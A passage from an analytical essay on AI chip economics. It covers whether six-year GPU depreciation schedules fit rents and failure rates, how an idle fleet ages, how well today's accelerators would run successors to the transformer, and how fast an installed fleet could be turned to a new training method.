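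The sums at stake have grown since then. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) puts the four largest buyers' planned 2026 investment at about $670 billion. If 60% of that goes on servers and network equipment that really last three years, a six-year schedule would understate depreciation on the 2026 purchases alone by nearly $170 billion by the end of 2028.

Smaller companies are more exposed if chips lose value quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that CoreWeave had $46.7 billion of property and equipment, mostly GPUs, and that some investors feared newer chips would soon erode its value. Spread over six years, depreciation would be $7.8 billion a year. Over three years it would be $15.6 billion a year, well above CoreWeave's annualized second-quarter revenue of roughly $10 billion, though some of the equipment may not have been in service yet.

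The companies reply that old chips are still useful. CoreWeave's executives cited inference as a use for them. Satya Nadella of Microsoft argued in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer, which is similar to the reason Microsoft gave for its 2022 change. In MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve*, an executive of a GPU cloud company said its fleet included working GPUs it had already fully depreciated.

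*Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) defends the estimates on other grounds. Accounting rules define useful life as the time a particular company expects to use an asset, so two companies can honestly choose different lives for the same chip. A company that plans to sell its chips early should subtract the expected sale price from the purchase price before calculating depreciation. If it buys a chip for $40,000 and expects to sell it for $15,000 after three years, it should record $8,333 of depreciation a year, which isn't much more than the $6,667 recorded by a company that keeps the chip for six years and then scraps it. Companies also eventually have to admit mistakes in their estimates, as Amazon did when it recorded about $920 million in charges on equipment it retired early.

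That correction gives investors little protection because it can come years after they have relied on the profits. Cooper is right, though, that long lives don't prove fraud. But Rajgopal (2026) cautions in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that a chip can still work without having earned enough to justify its purchase.

### Do rents support a six-year life?

Zeoli compared a six-year depreciation schedule with what an H100 could have earned. The chip cost $40,000 in the second half of 2023, including its share of the server, network and storage. Zeoli assumed that customers rented it 70% of the time at spot rates, with running costs of $0.40 an hour and a rental price of $2.35 an hour from the fourth year on. After running costs, it earned $32,500 in its first year and $17,800 in its second, recovering its purchase price in less than a year and a half. It earned another $14,700 in its third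 year and would earn about $12,000 in each of the remaining three.

On these figures, six years isn't too long a depreciation period, but charging the same amount every year doesn't match the income well. The $6,667 charge equals 21% of the income in the first year and 56% in the sixth. Zeoli prefers the sum-of-years-digits method, which would charge 6/21 of the price in the first year, 5/21 in the second, and so on down to 1/21 in the sixth.

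Zeoli's estimate of early income is probably too high for a typical owner. One-year contracts in late 2023 cost about $3 an hour, much less than the spot rates Zeoli used. At that price, the chip would have earned about $22,600 in its first year, even if a customer had paid for every hour.

The choice of price series also changes how the schedule compares with the market. For an H100 bought in late 2023, these are the shares of the starting value that remained:

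| | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Book value, six-year schedule | 67% | 58% |
| Book value, three-year schedule | 33% | 17% |
| Rent, SemiAnalysis composite | 43% | 42% |
| Rent, one-year contracts | 57% | 79% |

By October 2025, contract rents had fallen further than a six-year depreciation schedule implied. SemiAnalysis recalls that financial analysts were then criticizing companies that used six years. Burry made his accusation within weeks of the low point. Five months later, the shortage had pushed contract rents well above the six-year schedule, although the composite was still below it. Contract rents and the composite both stayed above a three-year schedule throughout.

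However, a chip's rent can't be compared directly with its book value. Rajgopal points out that rent is income over a period, while the buyer of a used chip pays for all the rent they expect it to earn in future. A chip that still rents for 79% of its original rate is worth less than 79% of its original price because it has fewer years left to earn rent.

The A100 is a better test because it has been in use for all six years. Amazon rented it out for $4.10 an hour in 2020, and by September 2026 it rented for $1.02 to $1.58. At $1.30, an A100 that is always rented brings in about $7,900 a year after running costs, while a six-year depreciation schedule values it at nothing. In August 2026, CoreWeave signed an A100 contract that runs until 2029, so the chip's working life is longer than three years. But the A100 benefited from events that may not be repeated for a chip bought in 2026, especially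 in a general stall. ChatGPT appeared two years after the A100's launch, and a severe shortage began when the chip was nearly six years old.

Many of the people who compare depreciation schedules with rents have a financial interest in the answer. Chip owners report higher profits when they assume that chips last longer. Ornn, a price-data company, sells protection against falls in the resale value of GPUs, and a16z crypto's *Investing in Ornn*, written by one of Ornn's investors, promotes this protection as a replacement for "crude straight-line depreciation schedules". Lenders have money at risk, and according to Zeoli, borrowers usually repay chip-backed loans over three to five years. However, *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that CoreWeave's lenders accepted a six-year straight-line schedule, though they did not count on any resale value at the end.

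### How often chips fail

Some articles still give a much shorter physical life. Sayers (2026), in *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*, says data centers wear out GPUs in one to three years. Zeoli traces this claim to a single 2024 post that quoted an unnamed Alphabet architect. Alphabet's head of infrastructure has since said the company runs seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full utilization.

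McNulty's figure of 9% of GPUs failing each year probably comes from Meta's paper on Llama 3. Meta trained the model on 16,384 H100s, and over 54 days the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the stoppages and GPU memory caused 72. Those 220 events equal about nine a year per 100 chips, but they are interruptions to a job, not necessarily permanent failures. Most memory errors need only a restart, after which the chip stops using the damaged part of its memory.

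Replacements are much rarer. Delta, a cluster at the US supercomputing center NCSA, had 448 A100s under observation for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days. Its operators replaced six cards in total, or 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s per year. At those rates, a cluster of 200,000 chips would lose two to five a day, compared with nearly 50 on McNulty's figure. The H100 rate works out to only two replaced cards, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3% per year.

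Oak Ridge National Laboratory has a longer record, having run 27,756 V100s for five and a half years and kept them busy more than 80% of the time. Only 0.4% of them had a double-bit error, a memory fault that the chip can detect but not repair. That figure excludes other kinds of failure, and newer chips run hotter than the V100. Even so, nothing in these records suggests that a fleet would wear out during a stall of a few years.

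### When an owner removes a working chip

Large cloud providers have kept some chips in service for about seven to nine years. Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after launch. Microsoft's cloud retired the V100 after eight years, and both companies retired the older K80 after about seven. Zeoli says none of these chips were retired because they had stopped working. But these dates are for the last chips of each type, and many others may have been retired earlier. Nvidia can also shorten a chip's useful life by dropping support for it in new versions of its software, as it did with the V100's generation after eight years.

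The simplest reason to switch off a chip is that its rent no longer covers its running cost. An A100 costs about $0.40 an hour to run, including $0.05 for electricity, so its rent would have to fall by more than two-thirds before this happened. Bitcoin mining machines are a discouraging precedent. According to DSHR's Blog's *Depreciation* (2025), their economic life was about 16 months, while their owners' accounts assumed five years. More power-efficient machines kept making them obsolete. This precedent is weaker for A100s, because electricity is the main running cost of a mining machine but only about 4% of an A100's rent.

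A chip can also lose its place while it is still profitable. If the owner can't get more electricity, each old chip occupies power that a newer one could use to earn more. Suppose a 10-megawatt building can hold either 10,000 old chips or 5,000 new ones. (All the figures are invented. The purchase cost of a new chip is spread over its life, and the old chips are already paid for.)

| Demand | Chips | Rent per hour | Running cost | Purchase cost per hour | Gain for the building per hour |
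|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10,000 old | $1.30 | $0.40 | none | $9,000 |
| Strong | 5,000 new | $6.00 | $0.80 | $2.50 | $13,500 |
| Weak | 10,000 old | $0.80 | $0.40 | none | $4,000 |
| Weak | 5,000 new | $3.80 | $0.80 | $2.50 | $2,500 |

When demand is strong, the owner should replace the old chips even though each one earns three times its running cost. If demand is too weak to justify buying new chips, the old ones stay. A general stall would therefore keep many chips in use longer, provided their rent still covered their running cost.

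Owners replace chips less readily than this calculation suggests. They lose rent during the changeover, and new chips may need different cooling or a new building. Cape Fear Advisors finds that owners rarely dismantle or move a rack once they have installed it. The credit agreements of the cloud companies CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale also forbid them to sell GPU servers in the ordinary course of business.

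### A fleet with no new orders

Suppose a company owns a fleet of new chips and stops ordering more. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Its figures for OpenAI, whose power capacity tripled each year while its computing power grew about fourfold, imply that performance per watt rose by about a third a year. If both trends continue and 1% of the chips fail each year without replacement, the fleet ages like this:

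| Years after the last delivery | Chips still working | Book value, six-year schedule | Cost of the same speed in new chips | Power those new chips would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 99% | 83% | 77% | 75% |
| 2 | 98% | 67% | 59% | 56% |
| 3 | 97% | 50% | 46% | 42% |
| 5 | 95% | 17% | 27% | 24% |

After three years, the fleet can still do 97% of its original computation. A rival could match it for less than half the original price and with less than half the power, but would first have to get the chips and somewhere to run them. So an overhang hardly shrinks over a stall of this length, but its owner's advantage over a newcomer shrinks considerably. If a slump reduced their sales, chipmakers might spend less on new designs, which would slow the fleet's loss of value, or cut their prices, which would speed it up.

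A chip's importance to the largest training runs depends on how many newer chips exist. As long as the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the chips in use today will make up 38% of total capacity after one year, 15% after two and 6% after three. The 16,384 H100s that trained Llama 3 in 2024 would equal about 1% of Colossus 2's capacity, although nearly all of them probably still work. If orders stopped everywhere, newer chips would no longer reduce the older chips' share of capacity, and today's fleet would still be available for the largest runs several years later.

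The world's installed AI compute is also young because it has grown so fast. Most of it could still be running in 2033 if owners keep it as long as they kept the K80.

A company that stopped expanding its fleet would report lower profit margins. New chips earn the most relative to their yearly depreciation charge, so a growing fleet looks more profitable than a mature one. In Zeoli's model, straight-line depreciation takes 29% of a fleet's income after running costs when the fleet grows 75% a year, and 40% when it doesn't grow. The model uses the high spot rents of 2023, so the real difference may be smaller. But margins would still fall even if no chip had failed and every customer had stayed, and investors could mistake this for a collapse in demand.

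### Buildings and power outlast the chips

A large part of the investment is in land and buildings rather than chips. At the end of 2025, Meta had spent $98.0 billion on the servers and network equipment it owned and $55.6 billion on its buildings, according to edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*. Alphabet's filing on edgar.tools (2026) shows that servers and network equipment made up about 60% of its technical infrastructure, while land, data center buildings and related assets made up the rest.

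Oracle spreads the cost of buildings over up to 40 years, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects data centers to last more than 30. In July 2026 Microsoft raised the estimated life of its data centers and offices from 15 years to 25, citing its "operating history and expected use of these assets", according to CFO Dive. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026) explains that the change also moves many of Microsoft's future leases into a category that doesn't count as capital expenditure. Microsoft's reported capital expenditure can therefore fall even if the company builds just as much, which could mislead anyone who watches that figure for signs of a stall.

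The cooling and electrical equipment inside a building usually wears out before the walls do. Cooper notes that US accounting rules, unlike international ones, don't require companies to depreciate such parts separately. Suppose a $100 million building consists of $30 million of cooling equipment that lasts 15 years and a $70 million shell that lasts 40. Depreciating it all over 40 years gives a charge of $2.5 million a year, while separate schedules initially give $3.75 million. Cooper thinks the US rules may make early depreciation of AI infrastructure too low even if every company estimates asset lives honestly.

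The owner of a site with power can also install new chips there much sooner than anyone could build a new site. If performance per watt keeps rising by a third a year, replacing three-year-old chips would give about 2.4 times the speed from the same power connection, for roughly what the original chips cost. Ordering and installing the new chips should take less than a year if the cooling is suitable and chipmakers have kept enough production capacity through the stall. In the meantime, the owner could start on a new training method with the old chips.

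## Would today's accelerators suit a successor to the transformer?

Owners of old chips can start using a new training method immediately only if the chips run it efficiently. A method that still trains transformers, as reinforcement learning does, would run well on them. A new model design is a harder case. Most of the candidates researchers are working on consist mainly of large matrix multiplications, which nearly all installed chips can handle. A design based on other kinds of arithmetic might run at a tenth of the speed or less.

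### The arithmetic of a transformer

A transformer, the design Google researchers introduced in 2017, is a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a list of numbers, and every layer updates the list in two steps. Attention compares the token with earlier ones and mixes in information from the most relevant, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. Both steps multiply the lists by large tables of weights. A chip can process many tokens together, so most of the work is multiplying one dense matrix (a table with few zeros) by another.

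If each token is represented by a list of d numbers, a standard transformer layer has about 12d² weights, and the arithmetic with those weights takes about 24d² FLOP per token. Attention, which compares the token with n earlier ones, takes another 4nd FLOP. With d = 8,000, the two amounts are equal at a context of 48,000 tokens, and attention accounts for most of the arithmetic only in longer contexts. When the model generates text, moving the weights and the stored context out of memory usually takes longer than the arithmetic.

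Chipmakers have designed accelerators to favor matrix multiplication. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 performs up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second in its matrix units but only 67 trillion 32-bit operations in its general-purpose units, a ratio of about 15 to 1. If a share s of a model's arithmetic can't use the matrix units, the model runs at roughly 1 / ((1 − s) + 15s) times the speed of one that uses them throughout.

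| Share of arithmetic outside the matrix units | Relative speed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 88% |
| 5% | 59% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 100% | 7% |

The formula assumes that arithmetic is the bottleneck and that the two kinds of unit do not run at the same time. It is crude, but it shows how quickly a small amount of unsuitable work can slow down the rest.

### How specialized the fleet is

| Kind of chip | What it runs | Status in late 2026 | Share of the fleet |
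|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs (Nvidia, AMD) | Almost any calculation with many parallel parts | In use everywhere | About 70% |
| Google TPU, Amazon Trainium, Huawei Ascend | Most neural networks | In use on a very large scale | Nearly 30% |
| Cerebras | Training and inference, especially fast inference | In commercial use | Probably under 1% |
| Groq | Writing tokens, alongside GPUs | In full production since August | Close to zero |
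| Etched | Inference for several model designs | First customer rack in July | Close to zero |
| Taalas HC1 | One particular model | Demonstration | Close to zero |

The two large shares come from Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which covers the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia shipped 65.5% of the compute from the five largest chip designers, Google about 22%, AMD and Amazon 5% each, and Huawei 3%. These shares may differ from those of the whole fleet, but more than a fifth of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025 was sold in that quarter.

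GPUs are the most adaptable because, alongside their matrix units, they have thousands of small processors that run ordinary programs. TPUs and Trainium chips also have general-purpose units, but they depend more on software that plans each calculation in advance, so getting an unusual operation to run well can take more work.

Cerebras, which makes a chip the size of an entire silicon wafer, expects core revenue of $940 million to $960 million in 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). Nvidia earned $111 billion from AI compute in nine months of 2025, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Revenue is only a rough guide to the number of chips, particularly since Cerebras now earns most of its money by renting out its own machines.

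Chips from Groq, a startup whose technology Nvidia licensed in December 2025 in a $20 billion deal, keep a model's weights in very fast on-chip memory. A rack of 256 chips has 128 GB of this memory and can read 40 petabytes a second from it, according to Nvidia, so each chip reads about 47 times as fast as an H100. But the memory is small, so a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would fill eight racks. Training it at 16 bytes per parameter would require the memory of 125 such racks, compared with slightly more than one 72-chip Blackwell rack.

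Nvidia therefore pairs the two kinds of chip, using its Rubin GPUs to process the context and Groq's chips to speed up generating the output. 凤凰网's *英伟达高管称Groq机架已全面量产 AI推理“低延迟”大战升温* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang planned to give Groq chips about a quarter of the data center space meant for coding. If other owners do the same, a growing share of installed accelerators will be of little use for training any model.

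Etched's chip used to be the standard example of one that a new model design would make worthless. In its original pitch, Etched said it had burned the transformer into the chip, which couldn't run most older kinds of neural network. Deutscher (2026) recounts in *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation* that the company later changed course and now makes inference chips for a variety of model designs. AI Magazine's *Etched Emerges From Stealth With Working Chip* lists Mamba, which isn't a transformer, among the models running on them.

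Taalas specialized its chip further than Etched ever planned to. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes Taalas's HC1, which has a small Llama model wired permanently into the circuit. Even a new version of the same model could need a new chip. The company says the HC1 generates about 17,000 tokens a second for each user. AMD (2026) agreed in August to buy Taalas and plans to combine its technology with GPUs.

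Specialized chips sometimes stay useful after the field moves on from the method they were made for. According to More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes*, Groq designed its first chip for convolutional networks, an older architecture used mostly for images, and later adapted it to transformers. Both kinds of network rely on matrix multiplication, so the change was smaller than it may seem.

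### Shorter numbers

Chipmakers also gain speed by shortening the numbers that chips work with. Halving the length usually doubles a chip's peak speed but leaves fewer possible values. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. Epoch AI believes that the major labs now widely train with 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's B300 performs about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. To make room for this, Nvidia cut 64-bit speed from about 40 trillion operations a second on the B200 to little more than 1 trillion on the B300.

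The B300 is therefore a poor chip for weather models and many engineering simulations, which need 64-bit numbers. Neural networks rarely need them, so most possible successors would lose nothing. The exceptions are methods in which small rounding errors build up, such as solving physical equations as part of a model's reasoning. A method that needed 16-bit numbers would not benefit from the B300's extra 4-bit speed.

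### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. The main example is neural networks. By 1989 researchers had most of the necessary algorithms, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the large matrix multiplications involved. Several groups built special chips for neural networks, but without a mass market they couldn't afford to keep improving them. In the 2000s, researchers discovered that GPUs, developed for graphics, worked well for neural networks. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

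Hooker's modern example is the capsule network, a 2017 image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, because much of its computation didn't fit their matrix units. Capsule networks may have had other weaknesses, and Hooker admits it is hard to know how an idea would have fared on different hardware. The neural network example is stronger because the same basic methods succeeded once suitable chips were available.

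*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can develop algorithms for chips that aren't yet widely available and so help create a market for those chips. It also recommends designing hardware and software together. More often, though, researchers change an algorithm to fit the chips they have.

The hardware lottery has two opposing effects on a hardware overhang. Labs test new ideas on GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips and tend to drop the ones that run badly, so whatever method they eventually adopt will probably suit the installed fleet. But this selection can also keep labs from recognizing a better method for years. In the earlier example, a new method matches the old one at 10^20 FLOP and doubles its relative efficiency with every tenfold increase in compute. If it also ran eight times slower per operation, it would use more chip time than the old method in every test below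 10^23 FLOP. To see its advantage, a lab would have to run a very expensive test of a method that had done worse in every smaller test.

A long stall could make this filter stricter. Pultz, in *Where AI Compute Goes When the Models Stop Getting Better*, expects a plateau to favor fixed-function chips, because a model design that has stopped changing is safe to build into silicon. Bitcoin miners moved similarly from general processors to GPUs and then to dedicated chips. Pultz's description of Etched's chip as running only transformers is out of date, and Etched's change of course is evidence against the prediction so far, though its customers made that choice while models were changing fast. Hooker cites an estimate that new hardware pays off only if it is used for more than three years, and a stall of that length would give chipmakers more confidence. The fleet would then become less useful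 for a successor the longer it took to find one.

### Recurrent and state-space models

A recurrent model summarizes everything it has read in a fixed-size state, which it updates at each token, so it doesn't need a cache that grows with the text. For the 30-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, the cache for a 16,000-token rollout takes 4 GB. If a recurrent model of that size kept a 200 MB state, the same memory could hold the states for 20 rollouts. This would help a great deal with generating text on existing chips.

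Training used to be the problem. Older recurrent designs such as the LSTM leave most of the chip idle, because they process tokens one after another. State-space models such as Mamba use a simpler update:

h(t) = a(t) × h(t−1) + b(t) × x(t)

Here h is the state, x is the new token, a sets how much of the old state the model keeps, and b sets how much of the new token it adds. Two updates in a row give a(2)a(1)h(0) + a(2)b(1)x(1) + b(2)x(2). Each token's contribution is a separate term, so a chip can calculate many terms at once.

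In 2023, Mamba's developers reported that it generated text with five times the throughput of a transformer of similar size. The original version did much of its training arithmetic outside the GPU's matrix units. For Mamba-2, in 2024, they rearranged the calculation into matrix multiplications, which made the central layer two to eight times faster on the same kind of chip. A method that suits a chip poorly can therefore sometimes be reworked to suit it better.

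Recurrent models are worse at recalling exact details from a long text, because they have to fit everything they read into their state. Several developers therefore combine them with a few attention layers, as Nvidia did in Nemotron-H and Alibaba in Qwen3-Next. Installed accelerators already run such hybrids, so nearly all of them would remain usable if developers switched to hybrids completely.

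### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with a block of blank or random tokens and refines the whole block over several passes. Measured speeds suggest that existing accelerators can run such models efficiently. In 2025, the company Inception reported that its small diffusion model for coding, Mercury Coder Mini, wrote 1,109 tokens a second on H100s. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), however, gives text diffusion as an example of a method that might be better in the long run but lacks efficient hardware.

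Diffusion models suit GPUs because each reading of the weights serves many tokens. Suppose the 30-billion-parameter model refines a block of 32 tokens in eight passes. An H100 takes about 18 milliseconds to read the weights for each pass, so the block takes 143 milliseconds, or 4.5 milliseconds per token. A transformer of the same size writing one sequence takes 18 milliseconds per token. The diffusion model does eight times as much arithmetic, but it uses capacity that would otherwise sit idle while the chip reads the weights.

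That spare arithmetic capacity disappears when a chip serves hundreds of sequences at once, and diffusion may then be slower than token-by-token generation. Groq's chips would also lose much of their advantage under diffusion, since their fast memory is most valuable when a model writes one token at a time.

### Very sparse models

Some large models divide their weights into blocks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. Each expert's calculation is still a dense matrix multiplication, so models with more and smaller experts would suit today's chips until the experts became too small to fill the matrix units. Memory and network speed would limit such models first, because the chips have to store all the experts and send each token to the right ones.

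Sparsity in individual weights is harder to use. If 90% of a model's weights are zero in no particular pattern, it needs in principle only a tenth of the arithmetic, but a matrix unit multiplies the zeros too. Since the A100, Nvidia's GPUs have been able to skip two zeros in every group of four, which at most doubles their speed. In 2020 Hooker expected the next few generations of chips to fix this mismatch, but they have mostly improved only on regular patterns of zeros. Cerebras designed its chip to skip zeros individually, so it could gain from a breakthrough in this kind of sparsity, but it makes up a tiny share of the fleet.

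### Continual learning

A continually learning model would keep updating its weights from experience after release. This would use the same arithmetic as ordinary training, which GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips do well. Inference-only chips would be a poor fit, and a model wired into silicon couldn't change its weights at all.

The main difficulty arises if each customer's copy of the model learns separately. If each customer had a complete set of weights, a chip could no longer read the weights once for many customers, and the 30-billion-parameter model would use at most 0.3% of an H100's peak speed. Giving each customer only a small set of extra weights, perhaps 1% of the total, would require much less reading. For 128 customers, the chips would read 137 GB per token, instead of 60 GB without the extra weights, and take 2.3 times as long, a considerable but bearable slowdown. How well continual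 learning suits the installed chips therefore depends on how much of the model has to change for each customer.

### World models

A world model predicts how an environment will change, for example what a robot's camera will see if the robot moves its arm. Many current world models are transformers or diffusion models trained on video, so they suit the same accelerators. They need more storage and data handling than language models do. One second of uncompressed video at 1280 by 720 pixels and 24 frames a second takes up 66 MB, while a language model writing 50 tokens a second produces a few hundred bytes in that time.

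Training in a detailed simulated world could also require rendering graphics. Nvidia's large AI chips lack the ray-tracing units that its gaming and workstation GPUs use to draw realistic light and shadow. An owner could add graphics cards for the simulator and keep the AI chips for the model, much as labs add CPUs for reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

### Spiking networks

Spiking networks imitate the brain more closely. Each neuron adds up its inputs and sends a brief pulse when the total passes a threshold. Most neurons are silent most of the time. If 2% of them fire in a step, a chip that responds only to pulses can skip 98% of the work. A GPU either does the multiplications for the silent neurons anyway or takes time to find the active ones and fetch their connections, which are scattered across its memory.

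Neuromorphic chips handle pulses directly, but very few exist. Intel's Hala Point, which the company described in 2024 as the world's largest neuromorphic system, has 1,152 chips and 1.15 billion artificial neurons, compared with about 85 billion neurons in a human brain.

Some spiking models do run well on ordinary accelerators. In 2025, Chinese researchers trained SpikingBrain, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX and reached 23.4% utilization, a normal figure for pretraining. They converted the pulses into whole numbers that the GPUs could multiply in the usual way. As a result, the silent neurons saved the GPUs little work, and the model's speed on long texts came mainly from forms of attention that need less computation. SpikingBrain is evidence that brain-inspired ideas can be adapted to GPUs, but it is weaker evidence that a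 pure spiking network would suit them.

### How much of the fleet would survive

The speeds in this table come from the formula for work outside the matrix units. The lines between the three kinds of change are a matter of judgment.

| Change of method | Example | Usable share of the fleet | Speed compared with a transformer | Overhang lost, in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Diffusion, state-space hybrids, more experts | About 99% | 59% to 100% | Up to 0.2 |
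| Moderate | A design with 10% to 50% of its arithmetic outside the matrix units | GPUs (about 70%), perhaps the rest with new software | 12.5% to 42% | 0.4 to 0.9, or 0.5 to 1.1 with GPUs alone |
| Radical | A pure spiking network, or a method that needs analog chips | Nearly none at a competitive speed | 7% or less | At least 1.2 |

A mild change seems most likely, because the leading candidates already run on existing chips and labs would have trouble discovering methods that don't. A moderate change could still leave a substantial overhang. At an eighth of the usual speed, Anthropic's whole December 2025 fleet could do about four times as much useful arithmetic in 100 days as a 10^26 FLOP run, compared with 31 times at full speed. The change would also affect some companies more than others. Epoch AI finds that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly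 because of its TPUs, so Google would lose much of its lead if the new method ran well only on GPUs.

Friedman, in *What if We're Building too Much AI Infrastructure?*, warns that analog, optical or neuromorphic chips could strand today's data centers, and compares the result to dead shopping malls. Friedman gives no data on how close such chips are, and a reader objects that buildings with power and cooling get reused, as when a Chicago printing plant became a data center. Friedman also counts more efficient algorithms as a threat. They could reduce what the chips earn, but an algorithm that ran on existing GPUs and needed a tenth of the compute would make the overhang ten times larger.

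If a breakthrough required new chips, the old fleet would contribute little beyond its buildings and power connections. Hooker estimated that a new chip takes two to three years to develop, and hardware based on new materials 10 to 20. The current cost can be roughly gauged from Etched, which had raised $800 million before it shipped its first rack (*Frontier Inference Clusters*, 2026). Factories would then have to mass-produce the new chips, so the method would spread only as fast as the chips were made.

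## How quickly could the installed fleet be turned to a new training method?

If a new training method runs well on existing chips, a company can immediately start using it on a few of them. Releasing a model trained with the method on a large part of the fleet would probably take another three to eighteen months. Extra chips would speed up only some of that work.

### From a first experiment to a released model

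| Stage | Fast | Slow | Would more chips shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the method at small scale | 2 weeks | 3 months | Slightly, by running more variants at once |
| Test it at rising scale | 1 month | 6 months | Yes, but each test has a minimum length |
| Free the chips | 1 week | 3 months | Yes, if some are easy to spare |
| Adapt the software and collect data | 1 month | 9 months | A little, through AI agents and synthetic data |
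| Train the model | 1 month | 4 months | Yes, up to a limit |
| Test and serve the model | 2 weeks | 3 months | Serving yes, testing hardly |

These lengths are judgments rather than measurements. If done one after another, the stages would take about 4 months in the fast case and 28 in the slow case. But a company can run larger tests, free chips and rewrite software at the same time, which cuts the totals to about 3 and 19 months. In the fast case, the new model would be out long before anyone could finish a data center begun on the day of the discovery. In the slow case, the first buildings of that data center might open before the model was out, so the chips installed at the time of the discovery would give their owner a much smaller head start.

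An initial confirmation that a new training method works takes few chips. About half of the pretraining techniques that Barnett studied could have been developed on eight H100s or fewer, so researchers spend most of their time at this stage thinking and debugging.

The larger tests take longer. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to work out how to scale up reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics problems. A cluster of 100,000 chips performs that many GPU-hours in four hours, but the project would have taken much longer even there, because each round of tests depended on the one before. The researchers compared design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, tested the best combination for 16,000, and then did a single run of 100,000. They found that methods that do better with a small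 amount of compute can do worse with a large amount.

They also fitted a curve to the first half of the longest run, and it predicted the second half closely. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that such forecasts are highly reliable for mathematics up to twice the compute, but vary more for coding and planning. A lab that went from 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP by doubling the compute each time would need ten tests, or nearly five months if each test took two weeks. Tenfold jumps would take only three tests, or six weeks, but would go well beyond the range in which either study checked its forecasts.

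Freeing chips can be quick. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated network between the company's Fairwater data centers that lets it switch GPUs between pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation. A lab may not need to free very many. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that the Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 such runs a month. Renting extra chips for small jobs used to be quick too, and Epoch AI notes that Google Cloud accepted reservations as little as six hours ahead. But this works only when cloud providers have spare chips, and in 2026 they often didn't. Taking chips back from a tenant is slower. SpaceX, for example, has to give Anthropic 90 days' notice.

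Software problems can delay a company that has enough chips. Khatri and colleagues used one program to generate rollouts and another to train on them, and the two calculated slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Switching the model's last layer to 32-bit numbers raised the highest success rate that their curve predicted from 52% to 61%. More chips would not have fixed this, because the mismatch limited how good the model could get with any amount of compute.

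New methods may also need new data. When xAI scaled up reinforcement learning for Grok 4, it had to collect problems with checkable answers in many fields, because its earlier problems were mostly in mathematics and coding.

The last stage, release, can take months even when the model already exists. OpenAI had announced o3 by January 2025 but didn't release it until April 16. Serving the model can then take more chips than expected. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* calculates that the first reasoning models took only about 1% more compute to train than their base models but generated around 30 times as many tokens per answer.

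### How much data has to pass between sites

A training run can use the whole fleet only if chips in different places can work on the same model. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's largest site held less than half of the company's compute, measured in H100-equivalents. Such splits have become more common since then. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators are outgrowing single data centers.

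Engineers split a training run in three main ways. In tensor parallelism, several chips share each matrix multiplication. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips handles some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next group. In data parallelism, each group has a complete copy of the model and processes different text. Tensor parallelism needs constant communication, so engineers keep it within a server or rack. Data parallelism is the easiest to spread over several sites, because sites need to communicate only once per update.

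For each update, every site calculates a gradient from its part of a batch of text, and the sites combine their gradients before starting the next batch. A gradient has one number for each parameter, so the sites have to exchange more data when they train a larger model.

Larger batches reduce the number of updates, and so the amount of communication, but only up to a point. A gradient from a small batch is a noisy estimate of the best adjustment, and adding text to the batch makes it more accurate. Beyond a threshold called the critical batch size, more text hardly improves the estimate. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* cites evidence that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training text, and estimates it at 1.1 billion tokens for a run on 2,000 trillion tokens.

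That estimate comes from a plan for a hypothetical run on 3.7 million GPUs at 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. The table compares that run with the earlier 10^26 FLOP example, assuming 16-bit gradients and the same square-root rule.

| | Run of 10^26 FLOP | Epoch AI's run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.4 trillion | 72 trillion, of which 4 trillion are active per token |
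| Training text | 40 trillion tokens | 2,000 trillion tokens |
| Critical batch size | 160 million tokens | 1.1 billion tokens |
| Number of updates | 260,000 | 1.8 million |
| Time per update in a 100-day run | 34 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| Link speed needed to add at most 5% to the time | 4 terabits per second | 6,000 terabits per second |

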